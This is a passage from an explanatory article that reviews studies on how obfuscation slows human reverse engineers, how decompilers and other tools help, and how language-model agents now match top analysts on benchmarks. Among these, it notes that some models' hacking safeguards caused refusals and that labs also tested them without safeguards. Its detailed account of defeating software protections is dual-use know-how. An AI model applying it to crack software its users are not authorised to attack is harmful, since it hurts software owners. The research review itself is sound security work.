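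Adding a second layer of obfuscation made failure much more likely. In an arithmetic quiz, 76% and 64% of students fixed the bug when the program had only one of the two layers, but only 33% did when it had both. Across all three programs, the odds of success (successes per failure) fell by a factor of up to 5.4. Students who succeeded took about six minutes longer with two layers, an increase of 14%. This increase is on the usual borderline for statistical significance, and Regano and colleagues call it significant in their results but not in their conclusions. Both main tasks used flattened code, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a second layer but not the effect of the first.

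A second layer may add more than six minutes, because the average covers only successful attempts. Suppose three people need 20, 40 and 60 minutes for a task, and obfuscation doubles each person's time. With a limit of 70 minutes, only the first person now finishes, in 40 minutes. The average time for successful attempts is still 40 minutes, but the success rate falls from three in three to one in three. An experiment with a deadline can therefore record a delay as a failure. It is unknown how long the students who failed would have needed.

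The same problem affects attempts to predict the delay from the code. Obfuscation researchers have long tried to do this with complexity metrics, such as the number of lines, the number of branches, or cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of independent routes through the code). Software engineers devised these metrics to estimate how hard a program is to maintain. The three metrics were almost perfectly correlated in Regano and colleagues' programs, so the researchers used only the number of lines. It predicted whether a student would succeed about as well as knowing which program and obfuscation the student had (0.894 versus 0.897, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But it did not predict how long successful students took.

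Even the link with success may have little to do with length itself. The longest versions were also the ones with two layers of flattening, so line count partly reflected how much obfuscation a program had. In the experiment with opaque predicates, tripling the length did not make students less accurate. Doubling a program's line count with an obfuscator therefore doesn't guarantee that the program is harder to attack.

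### Can students stand in for professionals?

Nearly all these figures come from students, most of whom had little or no training in reverse engineering. In Regano and colleagues' experiment, 89% had less than three months' experience of it. *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students* (Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey of 571 papers on software protection found only 21 that described studies with human participants. Its own wider search, which also covered malware analysis and reverse engineering tools, found 31 separate studies. Participants had more than a day in only two of the experiments, whereas reverse engineering Skype took many months.

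The usual defence of student experiments is that even if students are slower than professionals, the experiments can still measure the factor by which protection slows people down, provided that factor is the same for both groups. Viticchié and colleagues make a similar argument, and add that the best students probably solve problems about as well as hackers do.

Some evidence suggests that obfuscation does not slow everyone by the same factor. In the 2009 experiments, PhD students completed 0.24 changes a minute on clear code and master's students 0.14. On renamed code the rates were 0.07 and 0.06, so the PhD students lost most of their lead. With so few people, this could have been chance, and the larger set of experiments in 2013 found no reliable effect of this kind. But *Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently* (Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues,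 2018) reports a partial replication with 66 students, in which obfuscation again considerably narrowed the gap between experienced and inexperienced programmers. If obfuscation does slow experienced programmers by a larger factor, figures from beginners understate the delay for experienced ones. The kind of experience probably matters too. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, 2026) found that programming experience helped mainly within the language in which people had gained it.

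Experience of programming, however, is different from experience of breaking protections. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that Ceccato and others published in 2019, which some of Zhang's co-authors helped to run. In it, companies' own professional testers, chosen because they specialised in attacking that kind of software, spent a month attacking applications of between 7,000 and 338,000 lines. The applications combined several protections, as commercial products do. The testers looked for signs of protections they had met before and reused attacks that had worked on them. They also guessed which protections the developers were likely to have used, chose the easiest attack based on that guess, and adapted their tools when necessary.

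Some of this resembles what the better students did. In the code-splitting experiment, many students also left the protected function alone and worked around it. Students lacked earlier cases to draw on, though they improved with practice. Regano and colleagues found that successful students were about seven and a half minutes faster on their second flattened program than on their first, and some said the code looked similar. A professional who has beaten the same obfuscator many times may lose far less time to it than a student does. The student figures could therefore be too high for protections that professionals know well and too low for unfamiliar ones.

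The professionals attacked only protected applications, so the study can't show how much time the protection added. Repeating it with closer measurement would also be hard, because the companies refused screen recordings and structured questionnaires. They also kept the right to remove sensitive details, which left 11 gaps in the published paper. Their managers feared that adversaries could exploit leaked details of the testers' skills and methods. Independent hackers can feel the same way. When researchers offered $10,000 in prizes to people who would install monitoring software and attack protected programs, one Reddit user objected that this was too little for giving away techniques to a company that sells protection.

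Most experiments with students also leave out a large part of the professional's job. In seven of the nine that used obfuscated programs, students worked from source code. A professional usually starts from a binary, and decompiling it can make obfuscation harder to read. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line of the kind that flattening produces, `state = (value == 0 ? 9 : 4)`. After compilation and decompilation it can come back as

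`state = (ulong)(-(uint)(value == 0) & 5) + 4;`

The comparison gives 1 if `value` is zero. Negating 1 produces a number whose bits are all ones, a bitwise AND with 5 leaves 5, and adding 4 makes 9. Otherwise the comparison gives 0 and the result is 4. Experienced reverse engineers read such lines easily, but most students don't. Some protections also cause decompilers to produce incorrect code, and a student who has only worked with source code may not think to doubt it.

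### What would count as strong protection?

In 1997, Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed two criteria for judging obfuscation: potency, which is how much harder a transformation makes the code for a person to understand, and resilience, which is how well it withstands tools that try to undo it. A method can have one without the other. Hänsch and colleagues found that some obfuscation slowed people down significantly even though they had tools that could reverse it. People do not always use the available tools well. In the renaming experiments, the programming environment let students replace a meaningless name throughout the code once they had worked out its purpose, but inexperienced students preferred to leave the names as they were.

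Researchers rarely measure either property in a way that allows comparison between protections. De Sutter and colleagues criticise the field for this in their survey of 571 papers, published in its final form in 2025. They found recurring problems with which sample programs researchers choose, how they protect those programs and what they measure. According to Regano and colleagues, the survey suggests that people who build obfuscation tools may consider measuring strength irrelevant, too difficult or too time-consuming.

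Researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use for evaluating obfuscation, and some can't be computed on an obfuscated binary because even the best disassemblers can't recover its structure. Testing every important combination of program and protection on people would probably cost too much. Companies that sell protection therefore tend to hire testers to attack their products, which can reveal a weakness but doesn't produce a figure that others can compare. De Sutter proposed new evaluation criteria in 2025, which Regano and colleagues consider promising but still mainly theoretical.

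Most experiments with students have tested a single, simple transformation, because anything harder would leave too few successes to analyse. Zhang and colleagues point out that commercial protection combines several methods chosen to reinforce one another, so the results may not apply to it. Obfuscation slows people down, but a figure such as "twice as long" means little without a description of the task, the tools and the people who did the work.

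## Which tools cut the time before language models?

Reverse engineers had many useful tools before language models, but researchers seldom measured how much time the tools saved. In one of the two most notable human trials, a more readable decompiler helped students correctly answer far more questions about malware, possibly in less time. In the other, machine-generated names and types made no measurable difference overall. The evidence for the other tools is mainly their popularity with analysts and their sellers' claims.

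In the rough model T = N × s / v, a tool can save time by lowering s, the share of the program a person has to read, or by raising v, the speed at which they read it. Lowering s can save the most time on large programs.

| Tool | Work it took over | Main effect | Evidence that it saves people time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive disassembler | Decoding instructions, finding where the program uses something | Skipping code | Very wide use |
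| Library recognition | Identifying standard functions | Skipping code | Share of code removed, no timings |
| Decompiler | Combining instructions into expressions and loops | Faster reading | A trial of three decompilers, none against plain disassembly |
| Comparison of versions | Finding what an update changed | Skipping code | No known trial |
| Debugger and tracing | Working out values and which code runs | Both | No known trial |
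| Symbolic execution | Working out which input leads to a given place | Both | No known trial |
| Learned names and types | Guessing what variables stand for | Meant to speed up reading | A trial that found no overall saving |

### Finding the right place

A disassembler first has to decide which bytes are instructions, because a program's instructions and data look alike in memory. Cifuentes and Gough (1995), in *Decompilation of Binary Programs*, describe the usual method. The disassembler starts at the program's first instruction and reads on until it meets a jump or a call, then continues from each possible destination. This can miss code whose address the program computes while running. Windows programs are especially hard to disassemble this way because they have hundreds of entry points, and following calls from the main procedure leads directly to very few of them (Van Emmerik and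 Waddington, 2004, *Using a Decompiler for Real-World Source Recovery*).

In an interactive disassembler such as IDA Pro, the analyst can correct these mistakes by hand. The tool also keeps cross-references, which list every place that uses a given function or piece of data. To find the code that displays the text "Licence expired", for example, the analyst can select the text and jump to that code instead of working out the text's address and searching the instructions for it. When the analyst names a function, the tool shows the new name everywhere the function appears, so nobody has to work out the same function twice.

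Cross-references let analysts skip code, and they support the kind of search that Votipka and colleagues saw at the start of most jobs. Analysts adopted them widely. *Introducing Hex-Rays…*, a September 2007 post from the security company SensePost, remarked that it was nearly impossible to find a text on reverse engineering that didn't mention IDA. This popularity suggests a real benefit, but there seems to be no trial of how many hours cross-references save.

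### Recognising library code

A binary usually contains a lot of code that its programmers didn't write. Cifuentes and Gough report that a C program that only prints "hello world" compiled to 23 procedures, and a Pascal version to more than 40. An analyst cares only about `main`. The other procedures start the program up or come from standard libraries.

Tools recognise library functions by their bytes. For example, a function might begin with `55 8B EC 68 10 20 40 00 E8`. The bytes `10 20 40 00` are an address that the linker sets differently in each program, so a signature leaves them blank, as in `55 8B EC 68 ?? ?? ?? ?? E8`, and continues until it distinguishes the function from others. The tool compares each function in the binary with a database of signatures and labels the ones that match. Cifuentes built dccSign to generate signatures automatically for the decompiler dcc, and IDA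 Pro has its own version, FLIRT. A different compiler version can produce different bytes for the same function, in which case the signature won't match.

How much code this removes depends on how the programmers built the binary. Van Emmerik and Waddington worked on a speech analysis program for Windows whose owners had lost the final source code. The programmers had copied library functions into one of its files, and these functions made up 80% of that file's code section. The main file mostly called libraries stored elsewhere, and library code made up less than 5% of it.

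An analyst who can ignore 80% of the code may save less than 80% of the time. In this project the saving was small, because Van Emmerik and Waddington had already learned from an early prototype's surviving source code which eight or so procedures mattered. Experts also recognise and skip a lot of library code without help. But the labels help with the code that remains. Once a tool has identified a call to `strlen`, which measures the length of a text, the analyst knows that the value passed to it is a text.

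### From moving programs to reading them

Decompilers began as a way to move programs from one computer to another. According to *History of Decompilation (1960-1979)*, Joel Donnelly wrote the first one in 1960 at a US Navy electronics laboratory, under Maurice Halstead's supervision. It turned machine code into Neliac, a language related to Algol. *Neliac Decompiler* reports that Halstead saw such a tool as useful both for porting programs to new machines and for understanding or changing programs whose source code was gone.

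The early decompilers left part of the work to people. Housel's decompiler, built for a 1973 doctoral thesis, got 88% of statements right across six programs and left the other 12% to a programmer. Friedman's 1974 adaptation needed manual work on only 2% of instructions in its second experiment, but the programs it produced had nearly three times as many machine instructions as the originals. The percentages show how much code needed manual work, but nobody reported how long that work took.

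Halstead did study the labour of building the tools, and reported in 1970 that halving the share of instructions a decompiler got wrong took about as much work as its developers had already put in. The share still wrong was therefore inversely proportional to the total work. A decompiler that handled 90% of instructions correctly after one year of work would need two years in total to reach 95%, and ten to reach 99%. The work grew this way because developers dealt with the easy cases first, and each harder case needed its own code.

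Cifuentes's 1994 thesis and its decompiler, dcc, set the pattern for later tools. One part of dcc handled the processor, another handled the output language, and a middle part did the analysis independently of both. Abusabha and Hwang date the modern era of decompilation from this work. *History Of Decompilation 3* records that Ilfak Guilfanov, who wrote IDA Pro, released the Hex-Rays decompiler as a commercial add-on in 2007. The main effect of Ghidra's release in 2019 was to make a decompiler available for free, rather than to remove steps from the work.

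### One function, stage by stage

*Helping Johnny To Analyze Malware* (Yakdan, Dechand and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short function that calls another function, `foo`, on 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a limit, and multiplies the results. Its machine code has 21 instructions. The table shows what a decompiler does to the multiplication and the loop around it. In the table, `eax` and `edx` are registers, `m1` and `m2` are the places in memory that hold the counter and the running product, and `a1` is the limit.

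| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Intermediate form | `eax = foo(m1)`; `edx = eax`; `eax = m2`; `eax = eax * edx`; `m2 = eax` |
| Data flow | `m2 = m2 * foo(m1)` |
| Types | `m1`, `m2` and `a1` are whole numbers that can be negative |
| Control structure | an `if (a1 > 0)` around a `do … while (m1 < a1)` loop |
| Printed code | a single `for` loop with a counter named `i` |

The decompiler first translates each instruction into a simpler intermediate form. Ordinary PC processors have more than 600 instructions (Yakdan, 2018, *A Human-Centric Approach For Binary Code Decompilation*), and the intermediate form lets the later stages ignore most of that variety. Decompilers also look for idioms, which are instruction sequences whose purpose isn't obvious from the separate instructions. For example, a compiler may divide by 6 by multiplying by 715,827,883 and keeping the upper half of the 64-bit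 result. This works because 715,827,883 is almost exactly 2³² / 6, but someone reading assembly has to know the trick already. In 2004 Van Emmerik and Waddington still had to replace such sequences by hand.

Data-flow analysis then traces where each value comes from. The register `eax` holds three different values in the five lines of intermediate code, so many decompilers number them `eax1`, `eax2` and `eax3`. Each numbered name gets its value in only one place, so the decompiler can safely replace the name with the expression that defines it. After these replacements, nothing uses the registers, and the decompiler deletes the lines that set them, which reduces the five lines to one. If the function reads a value it hasn't set, such as the limit here, that value must come from the caller, so the decompiler lists it as a parameter.

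To infer types, the decompiler starts where the code makes them certain. The value passed to `strlen` must be text, and some instructions work only on whole numbers and others only on numbers with a fractional part. The decompiler then spreads this information through the program. For example, if the code copies x into y, the two should have compatible types.

The fourth stage turns jumps into loops and conditions. The compiler has placed one test before the loop, to skip it if the limit is zero or less, and another at the end, to decide whether to repeat it. Most decompilers look for known patterns of jumps, in this case an `if` around a `do-while`. When nothing matches, they print a `goto`, which continues from another line, and the reader has to follow the jump. Yakdan ran Hex-Rays on a sample of the Zeus malware and got 1,571 `goto` statements in 49,514 lines, or about one every 32 lines.

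Yakdan's own decompiler, Dream, avoids `goto` altogether by working from the meaning of loops and conditions instead of a list of patterns. An extended version, Dream++, tidies the code before printing it. In the example, the counter starts at 0, so the test `a1 > 0` before the loop is equivalent to `m1 < a1` on the first round. Dream++ keeps only one test and writes the code as an ordinary `for` loop. It also names loop counters `i` and takes other names from known system functions, so it gives the name `szURL` to a value that the program passes to Windows as the address of a file to download.

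A mistake in one stage of decompilation can cause another in the next. If the decompiler fails to detect that a function takes a parameter in a register, it treats the line that sets the register as useless and deletes it, which leaves code that reads smoothly but is wrong.

### What decompilers were worth in practice

Decompilers mostly make code faster to read, but the analyst still has to choose what to read. In *Decompilers and Beyond*, Guilfanov (2008) argued that disassemblers were no longer effective for large modern applications and that analysts would have to switch to decompilers. Hex-Rays, the company he founded, advertised that its product "dramatically increases the productivity" of researchers. Both are a developer's claims about its own product, and neither includes a measurement of the time saved.

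Van Emmerik and Waddington logged their hours on the speech program. They recovered about 1,500 lines in 415 person-hours, or 3.6 lines an hour, not counting a first week of exploration. That is over a hundred times slower than the experts in Basque and colleagues' study read code, but the comparison is unfair, partly because the hours include a lot of work on the decompiler, Boomerang, which crashed often and could not yet handle programs of this size. The clients also wanted maintainable source code that gave the same results to the last decimal place.

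Van Emmerik and Waddington decompiled roughly half of the relevant code in the mathematical file and 8% of it in the main file. This satisfied the clients, because those parts contained the algorithm they had paid for. Van Emmerik and Waddington say the decompiler made the code correct and their own editing made it readable. When they translated a few procedures by hand late in the project, they introduced many small errors. No second team did the same work without a decompiler, so we can't tell how many hours the decompiler saved.

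### The trial on malware

Until 2016, researchers judged decompilers by counting things such as `goto` statements or lines of output. Yakdan and colleagues then ran what they describe as the first user study in malware analysis. They asked three independent analysts for malware the analysts had met in their work, and chose six functions. One decrypted a hidden part of Stuxnet, and another generated the internet addresses where the Simda malware would look for its controllers.

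Twenty-one students who had taken a malware course and nine professional analysts completed Yakdan's study. Each person worked on two functions with Hex-Rays, two with Dream and two with Dream++, without knowing which tool was which, and answered questions about what the code did. Yakdan counted a score above 70% as a pass.

| | Hex-Rays | Dream | Dream++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: average score | 38% | 51% | 70% |
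| Students: passes out of 42 | 11 | 16 | 30 |
| Professionals: average score | 61% | 79% | 85% |
| Professionals: passes out of 18 | 9 | 15 | 15 |

The students' gains with Dream++ were far too large to be due to chance, but the professionals' gains could have been, since there were only nine professionals. Students improved with Dream and again with Dream++. Professionals improved mostly with Dream, which has the cleaner loops and conditions of Dream++ but not its better names and simplified expressions. They may need less help with names, or they may have scored too high with Dream to improve much further.

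Students who passed were also faster with Dream++ on five of the six functions, but the times are much weaker evidence. On the Stuxnet decryption function, they took about 8 minutes with Dream++ and 57 with Hex-Rays, but this compares three students with two. On a function that downloads and runs a file, seven students passed in about 23 minutes with Dream++ and four in about 37 with Hex-Rays. On three of the six functions, only one student passed with Hex-Rays, and Yakdan didn't test the differences because so few students passed. Leaving out the students who failed probably also makes Hex-Rays look faster than it was.

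Some features of the trial could have favoured Dream++. Its developers ran the study, and the graders could tell which decompiler had produced the code because people's answers mentioned variable names. A pilot with two students had included two more functions, which took between 2 and 7 minutes whichever decompiler they used. Yakdan dropped both before the main study, which made a difference between the decompilers easier to detect but also means the results describe fairly difficult code.

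All the functions made sense without the rest of the malware, so nobody had to search for the right place. The trial therefore measured reading and gives little evidence about skipping code. Nobody worked from plain disassembly either, so the trial didn't measure the value of having a decompiler over having none. One participant wrote of Dream's output, "I think I'd rather just see the assembly," so it isn't safe to assume that the value is always large.

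### Comparing versions, running the program and solving for inputs

When a company fixes a security flaw, it often publishes the new binary without explaining the fix. An analyst can look for the flaw by using a tool to compare the old and new versions. The tool first matches identical functions, then matches others by features that survive small edits, such as the number of basic blocks, the jumps between them and the functions they call. Each match helps to find more. If function A calls function B in the old version, and the tool has already matched A, B's match is probably among the functions that the new A calls. Finally, the tool lists the functions that changed or have no match.

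If comparing two versions of a program shows that an update changed 12 of 5,000 functions, the analyst can ignore almost the whole program. Names and notes from an earlier analysis also carry over to the matching functions, so a company that tracks a family of malware needn't start again with each version. On these tasks, comparison may save more time than any decompiler, though no trial seems to have timed it. It works best when the same compiler built both versions. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026), a survey of 246 papers, explains that the same source code can produce very different binaries when the compiler, its settings or the processor changes. Finding similar code despite these differences is one of the survey's largest topics, with 37 papers.

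With a debugger, the analyst can stop the program at a chosen instruction and read a variable's value instead of calculating it. A tracing tool records which instructions ran. An analyst can record one run in which the program checks a licence and one in which it doesn't, then subtract the second list from the first to get a short list of code to read. Both tools show only what happened during the observed run, and malware may do nothing interesting until it receives the right command.

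Van Emmerik and Waddington relied on debuggers to test their recovered code. On one test, 19 of the 20 results were close to the original program's and the last was far off. They ran both programs side by side, stopping them at corresponding places and comparing lists of numbers by eye. They found that their translation was correct and that the odd result arose because the original program was extremely sensitive to rounding. They describe the search as laborious even with the debuggers.

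Researchers don't know how much time debuggers save, for good practical reasons. Some of the main timed studies did not let people run the program. In *reAnalyst*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2024) also point out that most experiments on obfuscated code record only when people start, finish or give up, so they can't show how long people spent on each activity. Recording people's screens would help, but when this team tried it, a researcher needed more than a minute to label each minute of activity.

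Symbolic execution works out which input would make a program reach a certain point. Suppose a program unlocks a feature only if `(x ^ 42) + 7 == 100`, where `^` compares the bits of two numbers and marks those that differ. The tool runs the program with the symbol x in place of a number and collects the conditions along each path. It then passes them to a solver, which finds that `x ^ 42` must be 93, so x is 119. The analyst doesn't have to do the arithmetic or try inputs one at a time. The same method can expose some opaque predicates. If a branch runs only when n(n + 1) is odd for a whole number n, the solver finds that no such n exists, and the analyst can ignore the branch.

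The difficulty with symbolic execution is the number of paths. Thirty independent yes-or-no decisions in a row produce 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion, and a loop can add more each time round. People therefore tend to use it on a small piece of a program they have already picked out. It is unclear how many people use it at all. *A Qualitative Evaluation of Reverse Engineering Tool Usability* (2022), which reviewed 288 tools, notes that many reverse engineers say they don't use the automated tools that researchers have built for them.

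### Names that a machine guessed

From about 2018, researchers trained machine-learning models to guess the variable names that a binary lacks. They collected large amounts of open-source code, compiled and decompiled it, and matched each variable in the output with the original in the source code. A model trained on these pairs learns which names programmers tend to give to variables used in particular ways. Chen and colleagues' tool, DIRTY, also uses the layout of variables in memory and predicts types as well as names.

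Developers usually score such tools by how closely the guesses match the originals. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether the guesses helped people. The 40 participants, including 30 students and 9 professionals, all had some experience of reverse engineering. Each answered two questions about each of four functions, which were up to 50 lines long and came from well-known open-source projects. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either the ordinary output of Hex-Rays or the same code with DIRTY's names and types.

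DIRTY made no significant difference to accuracy or time. People given its names took an estimated 26 seconds longer per question, with a standard error of 17. Two standard errors either way is a range from about 7 seconds faster to a minute slower, so a large average time saving on these questions is unlikely. The accuracy result is less informative, because the odds of a correct answer could have been anywhere from about 40% lower to 45% higher.

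A plausible name can do harm if it is given to the wrong parameter. Participants saw a function that visits every item in a tree of data and calls a second function, supplied by the caller, on each one. They had to say which parameter was the tree, which was the supplied function and which was extra information. DIRTY produced a sensible name for the supplied function, `cmp` (short for "compare"), but assigned it to the wrong parameter and named the real function `e`.

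Almost everyone who saw the ordinary output answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong. Both versions showed the code calling `e` and passing `cmp` to it, which was enough to determine the answer. People who answered correctly said they had checked how the code used each parameter, while those who got it wrong tended to say the names had made it obvious. Across all four functions, people who answered incorrectly also rated DIRTY's types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

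A bad name can also slow readers down without causing a mistake. On a question about another function, people who saw DIRTY's version took over three and a half minutes longer to reach the correct answer. DIRTY had named a variable `ret`, which usually means the value a function returns, but this function never returned it. Yang and colleagues suspect that readers had to check every `return` statement to be sure. DIRTY had also labelled part of a data structure `size` when it held the location of a list.

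DIRTY did better on a function that reverses the sign of a number. People with its version were more often right and were faster on average, yet many of them complained that its types had hindered them. Overall, participants strongly preferred its names to the decompiler's. Their opinions therefore did not reliably show whether the tool had helped them.

The developers' usual scores were no better at predicting how long people took. People mostly took longer when the names were closer to the originals, but this probably isn't a real effect, because the trial had only four functions. If DIRTY happened to guess best on a hard one, good names would coincide with slow answers.

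Removing names slowed the students in Ceccato and colleagues' experiments, but adding guessed names saved no time in Yang and colleagues' trial. The results may differ because the removed names were the programmer's own and the students had to search a much longer program. Yang and colleagues' functions each fitted on one screen. Guessed names might still save time in a large binary by pointing people to the right function, even if some are wrong, but the trial didn't include any searching.

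## What have language models changed for reverse engineers?

Language models can explain code, answer questions about it and, when connected to a disassembler, work through a program on their own. In an experiment with models from 2024 and 2025, they helped novices work about as fast as experts but helped the experts little. In 2026, three models working alone understood two small programs about as well as the ten best people did, in a quarter of the time or less. A newer model has solved most of the tasks in a set of programs about forty times as long, for around $13.50 each. Nobody seems to have measured how long a person needs to check such answers, so the saving in labour is still uncertain.

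### A model beside the analyst

Basque and colleagues first surveyed 153 reverse engineers who had used language models in their work. About two thirds found the models occasionally helpful, a quarter found them very helpful and 7% found them no help. The researchers used the answers to choose six commands to add to IDA Pro. Participants could right-click to ask a model to summarise a function, recognise a known algorithm, rename the function, rename its variables, look for security flaws or explain a library call. They could also use a chat window. The default model was GPT-4o. Each participant had these tools for one of their two programs, chosen at random.

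Basque and colleagues found that using a language model raised novices' understanding rate from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, which they put at a 98% improvement. They found no significant difference between these novices and the experts. However, they also give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain only about a sixth.

The experts' rate barely changed, apparently because help with familiar code shifted their effort to unfamiliar code without reducing the total. On four functions that implement standard algorithms, such as heapsort and Base64 decoding (Base64 represents binary data as text), experts with a model worked up to 2.4 times faster than experts without one. On two functions written specially for the program, they took more than three times as long.

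Experts also have little time to save on standard algorithms. If someone spends 12 minutes of an hour on them, working 2.4 times faster saves 7 minutes, and an expert would have recognised some of the algorithms quickly anyway. The rest of the hour goes on working out how functions connect, such as how the two flaws in Secrets work together. The right-click commands sent the model only one function at a time, so they could help little with this.

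Experts ended up with 84 names, types and comments when they had a model and 54 when they didn't, and novices with 67 and 41. People who added more of these themselves tended to score higher on understanding, but the number a model added was not linked to their scores. Basque and colleagues suspect that choosing a name helps analysts understand the code by making them commit to a guess about what it does. People who understand more may also simply have more names to give. The models named standard algorithms correctly 85% of the time, against 66% for people. On all other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be chance.

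The people who did best with a model tended to consult it early. Eleven participants asked the model all their questions about a function on their first visit to it, and nine of those eleven were among the ten with the highest understanding rates. The ten slowest asked roughly twice as many questions per function.

The command to look for security flaws was the only one that seemed to do harm. Three participants reported that RPC had a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a memory area, when it had none. A model had suggested the flaw each time, and each person spent more than twice the average time on the function concerned. Overall, though, mistakes were equally common with and without a model, appearing in ten written explanations each.

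### Agents on the same two programs

Doria and colleagues gave nine newer models the two programs with no person involved. Each agent could use 61 tools in IDA Pro to decompile functions, follow cross-references and inspect data. Like the human participants, it could not run the program. Each model attempted each program five times and wrote an explanation each time. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations against the seven facts. Three people checked 200 of its decisions, and it matched their consensus on 94.5%.

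| Average score (of 7) | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| **Top ten people** | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| **Middle 28 people** | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| **Bottom ten people** | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 |

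Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 participants by understanding rate on each program, then compared the agents with the top ten on score alone. Giving up early can raise a person's rate, but the ten scored close to the maximum on RPC, so this doesn't seem to have mattered much. Choosing the best people after seeing the results sets a high standard for the agents, since some of the ten were probably lucky as well as skilled. About half the participants had access to a language model on any given program, so some of the ten may have had help.

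An ordinary statistical test would have been a poor way to show that agents match people. If it finds no difference, the reason may be that there were too few attempts to detect one. Doria and colleagues therefore used a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data can rule out a shortfall of more than one point. They define

D = μ_agent − μ_human

where each μ is an average score. The test starts by assuming that D is −1 or lower. It rejects that assumption only if the lower end of the plausible range for D is above −1.

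The researchers tested GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a group on two programs, Secrets and RPC. On Secrets, the group averaged 5.07 and people averaged 5.50, a difference (D) of −0.43. The lower end of the range was −0.92, and the group passed. On RPC, the group averaged 5.20 and people averaged 6.70. The lower end was −2.21, and the group failed, largely because of Gemini's low scores. When the researchers tested each model separately, only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs.

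These three agents took 10.5 minutes on average for RPC and 11.1 for Secrets, while the top ten people took 75.0 and 46.6. An agent can work unattended, so if nobody had to check its explanation, the work would take almost no human time.

Some of the models may have been trained on the programs' source code, which was public before their training finished. The grading criteria and the human explanations were never public. *Reveree* (2026), a study of reverse engineering agents, raises a similar concern about puzzles with published solutions, which a model may solve by recalling the answer without analysing the binary.

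### Reading nearly everything once

The successful agents opened about as much of the code as the best unaided people, so they did not save time by skipping it. On RPC, the agents typically opened 96% of the functions and the best people opened 93%. On Secrets, the figures were 88% and 94%. The agents differed more in how they moved between functions. Doria and colleagues defined a "jump" as a move between functions at different depths of the program, neither of which called the other. Jumps made up 82% of the agents' moves on RPC and 7% of the people's. When people opened a function, they had seen it before 86% of the time, compared with 8% for agents.

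Doria and colleagues use the term "greedy fetching" for a strategy in which an agent pulls in code from all over the program and keeps it in its context window, the text a model can take in at one time. People can't hold 26 functions in mind, so they return to code they have already read and leave themselves names and comments. The most successful agents never renamed or annotated anything, though they had tools to do so.

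In the rough model T = N × s / v, these agents greatly raised the reading speed, v, and left the share read, s, roughly unchanged. The work would then still grow in proportion to the program's size, N, but a program of any given size would take much less time.

Agents opened a smaller share of the functions when the code was easier to read. When Doria and colleagues changed the decompiling tool to return the programmers' original source code, the three best agents opened an average of 65% of the functions in RPC, down from 89%, and 33% in Secrets, down from 73%. Their scores changed by much less than a point. Good names and types apparently let agents skip code, much as a word like "fuel" helped the students who searched the racing game.

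The tools often held back the weaker models. In another experiment, the models had no tools and instead received the whole decompiled program in the prompt. Scores rose by an average of 2.1 points on RPC and 0.8 on Secrets, and most of the gain went to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gemma 4, which runs on a single graphics processor, went from 3.2 to 6.8 on RPC and passed the test against the top ten people. The leading closed models' scores did not change measurably. Giving the models plain disassembly instead of decompiled code brought no reliable overall gain.

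### When the program no longer fits

RPC and Secrets are so small that the agents with the largest context windows never filled more than 6% of those windows. To see how widely greedy fetching could work, Doria and colleagues collected 4,000 Windows and Linux binaries, half of them parts of the operating system and half popular applications. They decompiled each one and counted its tokens, the fragments of words and symbols in which models read text.

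A million-token context window was too short for the decompiled code of 1.9% of the Linux system binaries and 39.1% of the Windows applications, with the other two groups in between. Disassembly used about twice as many tokens. Two thirds of the Windows applications did not fit in the shorter windows of models small enough to run on one graphics processor.

These figures measure what an agent could load, and it may still fail to understand a program it has loaded. An agent also does not have to load everything at once. It could search, take notes and discard what it no longer needs, as people do, but the agents in this trial had little reason to work this way.

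### From 400 lines to 17,000

Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, tested agents on much longer programs. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs and the systems for grading and protecting them. They wrote the programs from scratch so that none could have been in a model's training data. The programs average 16,916 lines and were compiled with different settings and protections into 262 binaries, each with six tasks that a computer can grade. Unlike the agents in Doria and colleagues' trial, these agents could also run the programs and use debuggers.

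The researchers call the collection SRE-Bench. An earlier version of the results appeared in August 2026 as Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench*, before the strongest models below were tested.

| Model | Binaries graded | Average score (of 6) | Solved all six tasks | Cost per binary | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | $13.50 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | $42.50 | 88 |
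| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | $34.70 | 123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | $23.60 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | $17.80 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | $0.50 | 61 |

The percentages leave out attempts that produced nothing to grade, usually because the model's safeguards against hacking made it refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused so often that it solved only 57% of all 262 binaries. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their models internally without safeguards or spending limits. In those runs, 88.0% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts solved all six tasks, and at least one of four attempts solved them all for 99.2% of the binaries. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1% on the same measures.

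The kind of program mattered a great deal for most models. The next table gives average scores out of six in the public test.

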